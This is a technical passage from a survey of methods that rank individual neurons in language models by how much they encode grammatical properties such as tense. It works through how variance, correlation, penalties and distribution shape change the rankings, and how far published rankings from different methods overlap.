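All three neurons in the next example have a variance of 1, so scale has no effect. Their mean differences are 1, 0.95 and 0.6. Neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 within each tense, and neuron 3 is independent of both.

Probeless orders them 1, 2, 3. The linear weights are

w(1) = (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = 1
w(2) = (0.95 − 0.95 × 1) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0
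w(3) = 0.6

so LCA without a penalty orders them 1, 3, 2. Greedy selection returns the same order. It starts with neuron 1, after which neuron 2 adds nothing to D² and neuron 3 adds 0.36. Neuron 2 alone predicts tense with 68% accuracy and neuron 3 with only 62%, but neurons 1 and 2 together do no better than neuron 1 alone, at 69%. Neurons 1 and 3 together reach 72%. A list of neurons that differ between the tenses should include neuron 2 near the top, whereas a compact detector has no need for it.

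Adding a ridge penalty with λ = 1 again changes the result. The weights become 0.354, 0.307 and 0.300, which restores the order 1, 2, 3, though the last two weights are nearly equal. As with the identical neurons 7 and 8 earlier, the penalty spreads the weight over both correlated neurons.

Neuron 2's weight is exactly 0 only because of the numbers chosen for this example. At a correlation of 0.99, neuron 1's weight would be 2.99 and neuron 2's would be −2.01. Neuron 2 would rise from last place to second in LCA, with a negative weight even though its activations are higher for past. Greedy selection would still put it last, because it would add only 0.08 to D². *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for a standardised linear regression with two predictors: the weaker predictor's weight changes sign when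 the correlation between them exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the outcome. LCA ranks neurons by absolute weight, so this sign change is not visible in its ranking.

Correlation also makes the weights harder to estimate. With 1,000 words for each tense, each mean difference here has a standard error of about 0.045 from random sampling. Even if Σ were known exactly, the weights of neurons 1 and 2 would have standard errors of about 0.14 at a correlation of 0.95 and 0.32 at a correlation of 0.99. As a result, two samples from the same treebank could produce different LCA rankings but very similar Probeless rankings.

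Recent studies of larger models find this difference in stability, although they compare directions in the vector space rather than rankings of neurons. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 linear probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each five times with a different fifth of the data held out. It measured agreement by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median cosine for the least similar pair of the five versions was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the probe weights, against 0.99 for the mean differences. Any two versions shared most of their training data, so versions from independent samples would probably agree less.

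*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from separate halves of the data. For English, using last-token vectors, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. The gap was not clear for Yoruba, where neither method produced a stable direction. The comparison used a fixed penalty and did not test the layers where the probe would have been most stable.

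### Example 3: a neuron that cancels another's noise

The last example has a neuron with no tense signal at all. The variances are again 1, and the mean differences are 1, 0.9 and 0. Neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 within each tense, and neuron 2 is independent of both. The linear weights are

w(1) = 1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.78
w(2) = 0.9
w(3) = −0.8 / (1 − 0.8²) = −2.22

LCA therefore orders the neurons 1, 3, 2, while Probeless gives neuron 3 a score of 0 and puts it last. The probe subtracts neuron 3 because it shares much of neuron 1's random fluctuation, as neuron 40 shared neuron 12's in the earlier example. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model predicts the disease better if it can adjust for the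 patient's age.

Greedy selection agrees with LCA here because, after neuron 1, neuron 3 adds 1.78 to D² and neuron 2 adds only 0.81. For a detector this is the right choice, since neurons 1 and 3 together reach an accuracy of 80% and neurons 1 and 2 reach 75%. But greedy selection's order is sensitive to small changes in the mean differences. If neuron 1's mean difference were 0.85 instead of 1, LCA's order would stay the same, while greedy selection would start with neuron 2. Neuron 3 would then add nothing at the next step and end up last, although neurons 1 and 3 would still be the best pair.

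Making the weights sparse does not reliably remove suppressors. With an L1 penalty of 0.1, the discriminant's weights in this example are 2.28, 0.80 and −1.72, so neuron 3 stays in second place. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that a sparse model may need the suppressor to predict as well as possible. A strong enough penalty does move neuron 3 down the ranking, but it also shrinks the weights of informative neurons.

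### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues studied the same problem in brain recordings, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and often treat a large weight as a sign that the sensor picks up the brain activity of interest. They distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model estimates the signal from the measurements, and its weights form a filter. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the measurements:

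h = a s + noise

Here s is the signal and a is its activation pattern, which gives the signal's strength in each sensor. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so a reader cannot tell from a single weight whether it helps amplify the signal or suppress something else.

Their main result is a formula for converting a filter into its pattern. If the backward model produces one score, wᵀh, the pattern is

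a = Σ_h w / variance of the score

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the vectors together. Each entry is the covariance between one sensor and the score, divided by a constant. For the linear discriminant, the multiplication by Σ_h undoes the Σ⁻¹ in the weights and leaves a multiple of Δμ. Under the assumptions above, Probeless therefore ranks neurons by the pattern of the same linear probe that LCA ranks by its weights. In Example 3, the conversion turns the weights 2.78, 0.9 and −2.22 into a multiple of 1, 0.9 and 0.

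Haufe and colleagues give an example with two sensors in which only one contains the signal, yet the best classifier gives the other twice as much weight. This is partly because the sensors have different scales. If each sensor were divided by its standard deviation within each class, the weights would be about 7.2 for the informative sensor and 5.5 for the other. Standardising would therefore correct the order but still leave a large weight on a sensor with no signal.

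They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting signal 60% and noise 30%. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. The converted patterns and the simple covariance between each sensor and the class all reached at least 0.96. These figures show how misleading weights can be, but the simulation made the distracting signal six times as strong as the real one, and tense in BERT may not be subject to that much interference.

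The language-model probes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* show a similar divide. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, while the cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The 0.99 is weak evidence that the pattern is correct, because the pattern and the mean difference are algebraically equal for a least-squares probe and should be close for similar probes. The low cosines are more informative, because scale and correlation were enough to turn the weights far away from the mean difference in these models. The probes separated successful from failed problem-solving states, so the effect may be larger or smaller for grammar.

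Patterns and weights suit different purposes. Haufe and colleagues recommend patterns for locating a signal and weights, which they call filters, for extracting it, as in a device that lets a paralysed person communicate. Patterns can also mislead when two properties are correlated. If most past-tense verbs in a treebank are also third person, a neuron that encodes only person will have different averages for past and present, and Probeless will rank it as a tense neuron. LCA can give it a low weight if other neurons encode tense directly.

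Much like a linear probe, the next layer of a language model multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up. It may subtract neuron 3 from neuron 1 for the same reason the probe does. Changing neuron 3 would then affect the tense of the output, even though the neuron contains no information about tense.

The same ambiguity affects some ways of testing importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analysed a classifier with two Gaussian features, one of them a suppressor. The pattern gave the suppressor no importance, but two common tests, which measure how much the classifier's performance drops when a feature is removed or its values are shuffled, gave it some. This result correctly reflects the classifier's need for the suppressor, but it is not evidence that the suppressor contains the signal.

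The three examples support the early suspicion of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues that weights are an unreliable way to rank neurons. Example 1 shows the effect of variance, Examples 2 and 3 show the effect of correlation, and the penalty changes the order in all three. Selection by performance, the alternative they propose, is unaffected by scale, but its order still depends on correlations. In Example 3, a small change in one neuron moves another from second place to last.

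### When the activations are not Gaussian

The derivation uses the same covariance for both values, but the actual Gaussian ranking fits a separate covariance matrix for each value, so it can find neurons that the other two methods miss. Suppose a neuron averages 0 for both tenses but has a standard deviation of 1 for present and 3 for past. Its Probeless score is 0, and so is its weight in a linear probe that uses it alone. The Gaussian probe can classify activations near 0 as present and those far from 0 as past, with an accuracy of about 74%.

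All three methods miss some other differences. Suppose a neuron's activations for present tense follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its activations for past tense are always very close to 1 or −1, with each equally common. The averages and variances are practically the same, so no method gives the neuron a meaningful score when it is considered alone. A more flexible classifier could use the neuron to distinguish the tenses well, because an activation very close to 1 or −1 is almost certainly past.

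Real word vectors contain dimensions that a Gaussian describes poorly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two dimensions of fastText, a set of word vectors that do not depend on context, that are informative about number in Portuguese but do not look jointly Gaussian. Their probe did not favour this pair, and they found it using a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for more extreme values. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this is a general weakness of selecting neurons by a probe's performance, because if the probe cannot model an informative neuron, adding that neuron does not improve the probe and the method does not select it.

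Probeless assumes no particular distribution, but it uses averages, which are sensitive to extreme values. If one of 1,000 past-tense words has an activation of 500, that word alone adds 0.5 to the neuron's average for past tense. Standardising helps here because the word also greatly increases the standard deviation.

### Whether single neurons are the right units

All three methods assume that individual coordinates are meaningful. Suppose two independent neurons have variances of 1 and mean differences of 1 and 0. By every method, neuron 1 encodes tense and neuron 2 does not. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both mean differences become 0.71, and the neurons tie under every method. The vectors still contain the same information, and a probe with access to both neurons is still 69% accurate, but the best accuracy from a single neuron falls from 69% to 64%. More generally, rotation never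 changes D² for the full set of neurons, but it can completely change the scores of individual neurons.

In a more extreme case, the information is spread evenly across the neurons. If 768 independent neurons each have a mean difference of 0.1 and a variance of 1, a probe that uses all of them is 92% accurate, but a probe that uses only one is 52% accurate. The true scores are all equal, so any ranking comes entirely from random variation in the sample. Two methods could then produce quite different lists without either being wrong.

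De Varda and colleagues give evidence that coordinates are somewhat more meaningful than random directions, so this extreme case is unlikely to hold in general, though individual properties may come close to it. Models can also store features in superposition, using overlapping directions to represent more features than they have neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the ranking methods explicitly identifies neurons involved in superposition. They add that, in theory, only the elastic net can find neurons with several functions and that Probeless cannot. The claim about Probeless seems too strong, since a neuron whose averages differ for both tense and number would rank high for both. However, Probeless cannot separate the two contributions when tense and number are correlated in the text.

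### Which cause matters most in a real model

The algebra shows that scale, correlation, penalties and the shape of the distribution can each change a ranking. Which of them accounts for most of the disagreement in BERT depends on the variances and correlations in each layer and on the probe's settings, so the algebra alone cannot identify it.

Researchers could find out why the rankings differ by removing the possible causes one at a time. If LCA and Probeless agree much better after standardising the neurons, scale was an important cause. If they still differ, researchers can multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix to convert them into a pattern. If this pattern ranks the neurons as Probeless does, that would suggest that correlation explains the remaining difference. Otherwise, the likely causes are the penalty, incomplete training or activations that are far from Gaussian.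 However, the causes interact. Standardising changes how large a weight each neuron needs, which also changes the effect of the penalty.

The explanations in the comparison studies are still conjectures. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the similarity between LCA and Probeless to their shared aim of finding the neurons that best separate the values. The ridge formula suggests another possibility, that a strong penalty pulls the linear weights towards the mean differences. This may apply especially to Fan and colleagues, whose λs were nominally 1,000 times those of Dalvi and colleagues. Fan and colleagues suggest that LCA agrees less with the other methods in the last layer because neurons there are highly correlated. Example 2 shows how this could happen, but they infer the correlations in RoBERTa and XLM-R partly from the agreement scores they are trying to explain, so measuring the correlations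 directly would be a better test.

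## How far the rankings overlap

The simplest way to measure disagreement between rankings is to count the neurons their top lists share. This needs no probe and no change to the model. It shows how similar two lists are, but not which is better.

### Three lists for the same attribute

Antverg and Belinkov compared LCA, Gaussian ranking and Probeless in two multilingual models: M-BERT, the multilingual version of BERT, and XLM-R, a later model trained on more text. Both have 12 layers with 768 neurons each. The nine languages were Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 13 attributes included common ones such as number, tense and gender, and rarer ones such as animacy and possession. Most of the languages had only some of the attributes, which left 52 combinations of language and attribute. For each combination, they ranked the neurons in layers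 2, 7 and 12, giving 156 configurations per model, and compared the first 100 neurons in each ranking.

Even random lists share some neurons. Each neuron has a 100/768 chance of being in a random list of 100, so the expected overlaps are

two lists: 768 × (100/768)² = 100²/768 ≈ 13.0

three lists: 768 × (100/768)³ = 100³/768² ≈ 1.7

For two random lists, the standard deviation is about 3, so an overlap of more than 20 would be rare.

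In all 156 configurations, the three methods' lists shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. This would be weak evidence in a single configuration, because random lists share at least two neurons about half the time, but it is very unlikely to happen by chance in all of them. The methods therefore respond to some common signal, although lists that shared only 25 of 100 neurons would also be well above chance. LCA and Probeless usually overlapped more than any other pair.

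### The same attribute in different languages

The choice of method matters more when researchers use a ranking to draw conclusions about the model, such as whether a multilingual model encodes an attribute in the same neurons for different languages.

Under Probeless, M-BERT seems to encode at least some attributes in many of the same neurons across languages. The top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French share 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. LCA gives less overlap between languages, and Gaussian ranking gives almost none. The choice of method could therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that the model reuses its number neurons across languages or has separate ones for each.

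Antverg and Belinkov suggest that Gaussian ranking's inconsistency may be a weakness. Redundancy could also explain it, because greedy selection tends to pick only one of two nearly identical neurons, and which one depends on small differences in the data. The Spanish list could then contain one and the French list the other, even though both neurons encode grammatical number in both languages.

The Probeless result could also be too high because neurons with large activations tend to have large mean differences for any attribute in any language, so they could appear in many lists. This cannot be the whole explanation in M-BERT, where some pairs of configurations share fewer neurons than expected by chance. In XLM-R, however, no pair falls below chance, even when the attributes differ. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes. A group of neurons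 with unusually large activations would produce the same pattern. Standardising the neurons before ranking them would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a larger study using another method, *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) found a moderate amount of neuron sharing across languages. They covered 43 languages and 14 attributes in M-BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They trained a linear probe on many sampled subsets of neurons, so that it could work with any subset, and then chose 50 neurons from the last layer by greedy search. Their method therefore combines a linear probe with the kind of search used in Gaussian ranking. To prevent memorisation, they allowed no lemma to appear in both the training and the test data.

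On average, the lists for two languages shared about 20% of their neurons, or 10 out of 50. Chance would give about 3 (50²/768) in the two models with 768 neurons per layer. Stańczak and colleagues tested whether the overlap for each pair of languages was significant, correcting for the large number of tests. The table gives the share of language pairs with a significant overlap for the five attributes with the most pairs.

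| Attribute | Language pairs | M-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Across all 14 attributes, about 14% of the pairs overlapped significantly in M-BERT, 30% in XLM-R-base and 42% in XLM-R-large. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that the models represent grammar in a way that is shared across languages, especially related languages and those with plenty of training data. This fits the results for number but is too strong for tense in M-BERT, where 92% of the pairs had no significant overlap. Languages without significant overlap may still share neurons, however, because the correction is strict and redundancy can hide sharing.

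The effect of model size is also unclear. Stańczak and colleagues report that XLM-R-large shares fewer neurons between languages than XLM-R-base. The share of significant pairs is lower in XLM-R-large for 11 of the 14 attributes, but much higher for number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all the pairs. Both studies found that XLM-R-base shares more neurons across languages than M-BERT. Since they used different ranking methods and layers, this finding is more reliable than any estimate of how much sharing there is.

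### How stable is a single method?

A useful baseline is the overlap between rankings that the same method produces from different samples of the same data. If two samples of Spanish gave different rankings, low overlap between Spanish and French would be weak evidence that the two languages rely on different neurons.

A single method can select different neurons when its training data is resampled. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, would answer questions correctly or make up an answer. With an L1 penalty, the probe kept between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 feed-forward neurons, depending on the set of questions. They repeated the selection on five resampled versions of the training data and measured overlap as the number of neurons in both lists divided by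 the number in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, which for lists of equal length means that roughly 62% to 82% of the neurons were the same.

Changing the penalty had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a probe with an L2 penalty on the same data and took the same number of top neurons from it. The L1 and L2 lists shared 1 of 10 neurons for general trivia, 2 of 8 for biomedical questions and 0 of 4 for a set of web searches. The L1 lists for trivia and biomedical questions shared 4 neurons, so for these two topics, changing the penalty altered the list more than changing the questions did.

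The lists probably differ because the selected neurons are correlated with others. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. These results concern made-up answers rather than grammar, and the lists are very short. In such a large set of neurons, even one shared neuron is far more overlap than expected by chance. The results still show that the same data and almost the same probe can produce different lists, so a difference between two languages' lists need not reflect a difference in how the model handles the languages.

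### Scoring rankings by votes

Fan and colleagues used overlap to judge the methods. They hypothesized that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one. They compared six methods: LCA, its lasso-only and ridge-only versions, Gaussian ranking, Probeless and IoU ("intersection over union"). IoU marks the words for which a neuron's activation is above a threshold. It then divides the number of marked words that belong to the concept by the number of words that are marked, belong to the concept, or both.

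The models were BERT, XLM-R and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. The concepts were 20 tags for parts of speech, 10 for types of phrase and 3 for meaning. For each concept, Fan and colleagues compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and averaged the results.

Two scores measure how much one method's list of neurons overlaps with the others. AvgOverlap compares the list with each other method's list, dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either (intersection over union), and averages the results. NeuronVote merges the other methods' lists into one consensus list, in which a neuron earns more points the higher each method ranks it, and then computes the intersection over union between the method's own list and this consensus.

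Suppose three methods each list four neurons, in this order:

- Method A: 3, 8, 15, 22
- Method B: 3, 15, 8, 60
- Method C: 15, 71, 3, 90

A and B share three of the five distinct neurons on their lists, an overlap of 0.6. A and C share two of six, an overlap of 0.33. A's AvgOverlap is the mean of the two, 0.47. For A's NeuronVote, the four neurons on B's list get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank, as do the four on C's. Neuron 15 gets 7 points in total, neuron 3 gets 6, neuron 71 gets 3 and neuron 8 gets 2, so these four form the consensus list. A's list and the consensus list share three of five distinct neurons, so A's NeuronVote is 0.6. NeuronVote tends to be higher than AvgOverlap because the consensus list leaves out neurons with little support.

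The table shows the results for part of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12. The last column converts AvgOverlap into the approximate share of a method's list that also appears in another method's list. This share is an upper estimate because the conversion uses an average.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Share of list in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 42% |
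| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 | 41% |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 39% |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 30% |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 27% |
| Gaussian ranking | 0.086 | 0.169 | 16% |
| Random list | 0.021 | 0.021 | 4% |

### What "over 60%" refers to

Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons. That figure describes the most similar pairs, and the average overlaps are much lower, at 0.09 to 0.27. In BERT, Probeless and LCA overlap by 66% in layer 1, and LCA and lasso by up to 64%. Ridge never overlaps with another method by more than 29%, and Gaussian ranking overlaps little with any of them. AvgOverlap includes all these pairs, so the low ones pull it down. Averaged over the six methods, it is about 0.20, which means that a typical pair shares at most a third of its top neurons.

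The pairwise percentages and AvgOverlap probably also use different units. If two lists of 50 neurons share 33, the overlap is 66% of each list but only 0.49 as intersection over union, because the lists contain 67 different neurons. The formula for comparing pairs is a plain intersection, although it uses the same symbol as the intersection over union in AvgOverlap. The numbers fit better if the percentages are simple shares. In layer 1, Probeless has an AvgOverlap of 0.262, so its overlaps with the five other methods add up to 1.31. If its 66% with LCA and 55% with lasso were intersection over union, they would account for 1.21 of this, and the other three methods would average only 0.03. That is barely above chance, whereas Fan and colleagues describe the overlaps of ridge and IoU with most methods as small but consistent.

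The L1 penalty may explain why LCA and Probeless give similar rankings. LCA and lasso both use an L1 penalty and overlap strongly with Probeless, while ridge does neither. This fits the earlier result that a strong L1 penalty favours the neurons with the largest mean differences. LCA's ranking is about as close to that of Probeless, which involves no training, as to that of lasso, whose loss differs from LCA's by one term.

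### Differences between layers and models

LCA agrees less with the other methods in the last layer. Between layers 6 and 12, its NeuronVote score drops from 0.544 to 0.391 in BERT, from 0.495 to 0.380 in RoBERTa and from 0.531 to 0.373 in XLM-R. Probeless falls less, from 0.550 to 0.515, from 0.589 to 0.580 and from 0.590 to 0.497 respectively. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that Probeless is the most reliable method. However, LCA's lower scores show only that its list becomes less like the others, which would also happen if LCA picked better neurons than the other methods in the last layer.

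For part of speech, Probeless has the highest NeuronVote across the layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, but LCA scores higher in 9 of BERT's 13 layers (counting the input to the first layer), usually by a small margin. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe Probeless as the method with the highest agreement across all layers and models.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. BERT and XLM-R have identical last-layer AvgOverlap values for four of the six methods, which suggests a copying error. The summary gives 0.269 for Probeless in BERT, but the values for layers 1, 6 and 12 average 0.304. Gaussian ranking in XLM-R has an AvgOverlap of about 0.18 in every layer, well above chance, but its NeuronVote is between 0.03 and 0.05 in most layers, close to that of a random list. The fall in LCA's agreement appears in all three models and is probably real, but its exact size in BERT is uncertain.

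### Does agreement make a neuron more likely to be right?

Taking a majority vote among methods improves accuracy when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods are each right 70% of the time about whether a neuron encodes tense. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree perfectly, but the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

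Three of the six methods, LCA, lasso and ridge, are linear probes that differ only in the penalty, so the six are not independent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could together outvote a different one. They argue that their scores avoid this problem because Probeless agrees with LCA, despite their different designs, but not with IoU, which also works directly from activations.

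The appendix to Fan and colleagues' paper gives evidence of a lobby effect, in which a method scores higher when closely related methods are among the voters. It compares Probeless with LCA using every combination of the other four methods as voters. Probeless scores higher with 12 of the 15 combinations, and the three that favour LCA all include lasso. The gap is widest when lasso is the only voter, with LCA scoring 0.516 and Probeless 0.449. Fan and colleagues call the results in all three cases comparable, but that description fits only the other two. Probeless also scores higher in most of the comparisons where none of its close relatives are voters, so a lobby effect does not fully explain its high score.

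Adding a near-copy of a method to the comparison can raise the method's score without adding any information. If someone entered an exact copy of Probeless as a seventh method, the AvgOverlap of Probeless in BERT would rise from 0.269 to (5 × 0.269 + 1)/6 = 0.39. The copy would get the same score and look like a successful new method. Fan and colleagues come close to this case when they use their scores to assess MeanSelect, the variant of Probeless that divides by a neuron's range. They treat its high scores as a reason for confidence in it, but its list overlaps most with that of Probeless.

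By contrast, Gaussian ranking overlaps little with any of the other voting methods, so we can't tell from its low score whether its neurons are worse or merely different. Fan and colleagues consider it more a theoretical than a practical problem that a method could find an entirely different set of good neurons, but the low overlap already makes it a practical problem for judging Gaussian ranking.

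Methods with different designs can also share errors because they use the same labelled words. Incorrect labels, or a correlation between tense and person in the treebank, can distort several rankings at once. Adding more methods does not remove these errors, but ranking the neurons again on a different treebank might reveal them.

Researchers had already debated the same issue for methods that rank the words of an input by their influence on a model's prediction. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether agreement between such methods is a good measure of their quality. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Among five methods, the average τ was 0.43 for an LSTM but 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they excluded pairs of closely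 related methods from their averages, because similar algorithms agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

Neely and colleagues argue that if agreement measured quality, at most one of their methods could be close to the ideal ranking. They reject this conclusion because several different rankings may describe a model equally well. Without a known correct answer, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. This objection also applies to neurons, perhaps more strongly, because neurons are often redundant. Neely and colleagues still consider agreement scores useful for showing that two methods are not interchangeable, and the neuron studies support this use well.

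### Merging several scores into one

Another response to disagreement is to combine the methods. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, merged three scores into one Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score for each neuron. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, and averaged the token vectors in each model's last layer to get one vector per sentence. For each property, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The sentences in a pair differ only in that property, as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" do for tense.

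The three components are:

- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures how consistently a neuron's activation rises or falls from the first sentence of a pair to the second. It resembles Probeless in treating each neuron separately, but it uses the ranks of the differences, so extreme values have less influence.
- Mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a sentence is the first or second of its pair. It can detect differences that leave the average unchanged.
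- Recursive feature elimination, which trains a logistic regression, removes the neurons with the least important weights and repeats this until 20 remain. Like LCA, it judges neurons in combination.

After rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1, Karwa and Singh compute

EDI = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

where p is the p-value of the Wilcoxon test, M is the mutual information, and R is the absolute weight in the final logistic regression, or 0 for a neuron that the elimination removed. They gave the Wilcoxon test the largest weight because it was a strong predictor of importance in their own testing. Different weights would give a different ranking, so merging the scores replaces the choice of a method with a choice of weights. With these weights, a neuron that only helps in combination with others, like the suppressor in the earlier example, can score little more than 0.2.

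Using logistic regression classifiers, Karwa and Singh found that the EDI score separates informative neurons from uninformative ones. For tense in BERT, a classifier with all 768 neurons was 99.75% accurate. The 11 neurons with the highest scores were enough to reach 95% of that accuracy, while the 100 with the lowest scores gave 46% accuracy, no better than guessing.

Karwa and Singh also tested whether the top neurons are specific to a property, and the result for tense was much weaker. They trained classifiers for tense on the top 25 neurons for each of the other properties. The most accurate classifier used the top neurons from the control data, which consisted of pairs of unrelated sentences. Those neurons should be close to an arbitrary selection, yet they predicted tense with 91.5% accuracy. The merged ranking reached a similar accuracy with fewer neurons, but high classifier accuracy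 alone does not show that a ranking has found the neurons for tense.

None of these checks compares the merged ranking with the rankings from its three components, so they cannot show whether merging helps. Karwa and Singh leave ablation to future work. They also evaluate the score with logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that supplies one of its components.

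## Testing a ranking with the probe that produced it

Researchers usually test whether a ranking puts informative neurons first by giving a probe only the top-ranked neurons and measuring how well it predicts the attribute. LCA and Gaussian ranking both got their first support from tests like this, published between 2018 and 2020, and each test used the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking.

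### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested LCA on a translation model and a language model. They first used masking, keeping the trained probe unchanged and setting the activations of all but the selected neurons to zero. For English part of speech in the translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top 10% and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. They concluded that the ranking was correct for this task.

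They then trained new probes on the selected neurons alone. Accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top 10% and 80.6% for the bottom 10%, so the gap shrank from 54 points to 8.5. The gap also shrank for most other label sets, but it grew for French and German part of speech in the language model.

| Model and labels | All neurons | Top 10%, masked | Bottom 10%, masked | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
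|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Translation, French morphology | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

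The wide gap under masking comes partly from how LCA ranks neurons. It puts neurons last when their weights in the probe are small. If only those neurons remain, the probe's scores barely differ from word to word, and it gives almost every word the same tag. The bottom neurons score 15.8%, only slightly above the 14.3% that Dalvi and colleagues got from every probe with λ₁ at 0.1 or above when they tried out penalties for English part of speech. Those probes probably scored 14.3% because all their weights were zero.

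The bottom neurons could therefore fail this test even if they encoded part of speech perfectly. Suppose neurons 7 and 8 are identical, and the probe gives neuron 7 a weight of 1 and neuron 8 a weight of 0. If every neuron except neuron 8 is masked, the probe makes the same prediction for every word. A new probe trained on neuron 8 alone gives it a weight of 1 and does exactly as well as a probe trained on neuron 7 alone.

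Masking can also make the top neurons look worse than they are, because setting a neuron to zero can push the probe toward one label. Suppose two neurons each average 4 for present-tense words and 6 for past-tense words, and the probe predicts past when their sum is above 10. If we set one neuron to zero, the sum averages 4 for present and 6 for past, so the probe labels nearly every word present. The remaining neuron still separates the tenses, but the probe would need a threshold of 5 to use it.

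In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues developed a compromise between masking and retraining. As in the study of neuron sharing across languages, they trained a single probe on many subsets of neurons. They replaced the neurons outside each subset with zeros. They compared this probe with a linear probe trained on complete vectors and with the Gaussian probe, using random subsets of 10 to 500 neurons from multilingual BERT and 29 combinations of language and attribute. Their probe generally extracted more information from the same neurons than either of the others. Retraining for every subset extracts the most, but it took several hours for grammatical number in English, compared with minutes or seconds for the other methods.

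Retraining has a different weakness, because the new probe may learn to recognise words instead of finding grammar in the neurons. Dalvi and colleagues computed a baseline that uses no neurons and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, or the most frequent tag overall if the word is unknown. For English part of speech, this baseline is 91.6% accurate, better than the new probe with the top 10% of neurons. A probe could therefore reach 80% or even 89% just by using traces of word identity. The small gap after retraining shows that the bottom neurons contain plenty of information that helps predict the tags, but some of it may be about word identity rather than parts of speech.

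Retraining can also widen the gap. For German part of speech in the language model, the gap rose from 23.0 to 45.5 points, because the new probe regained most of the lost accuracy with the top neurons but much less with the bottom ones. In this case the ranking clearly separates more useful neurons from less useful ones. Averaged over the part-of-speech and semantic tags, the gap after retraining is 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model spreads information over more neurons, but they note that the cause may be its architecture, which reads text in both directions while the language model reads in only one. Reading in one direction also probably leaves the language model with half as many neurons, which would make its bottom 10% a smaller set.

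### A penalty search that favours a wide gap

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues repeated the masking test on BERT and three other models, this time keeping 20% of the neurons. For part of speech in BERT, accuracy was 96.0% with all the neurons, 90.2% with the top 20%, 28.5% with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%.

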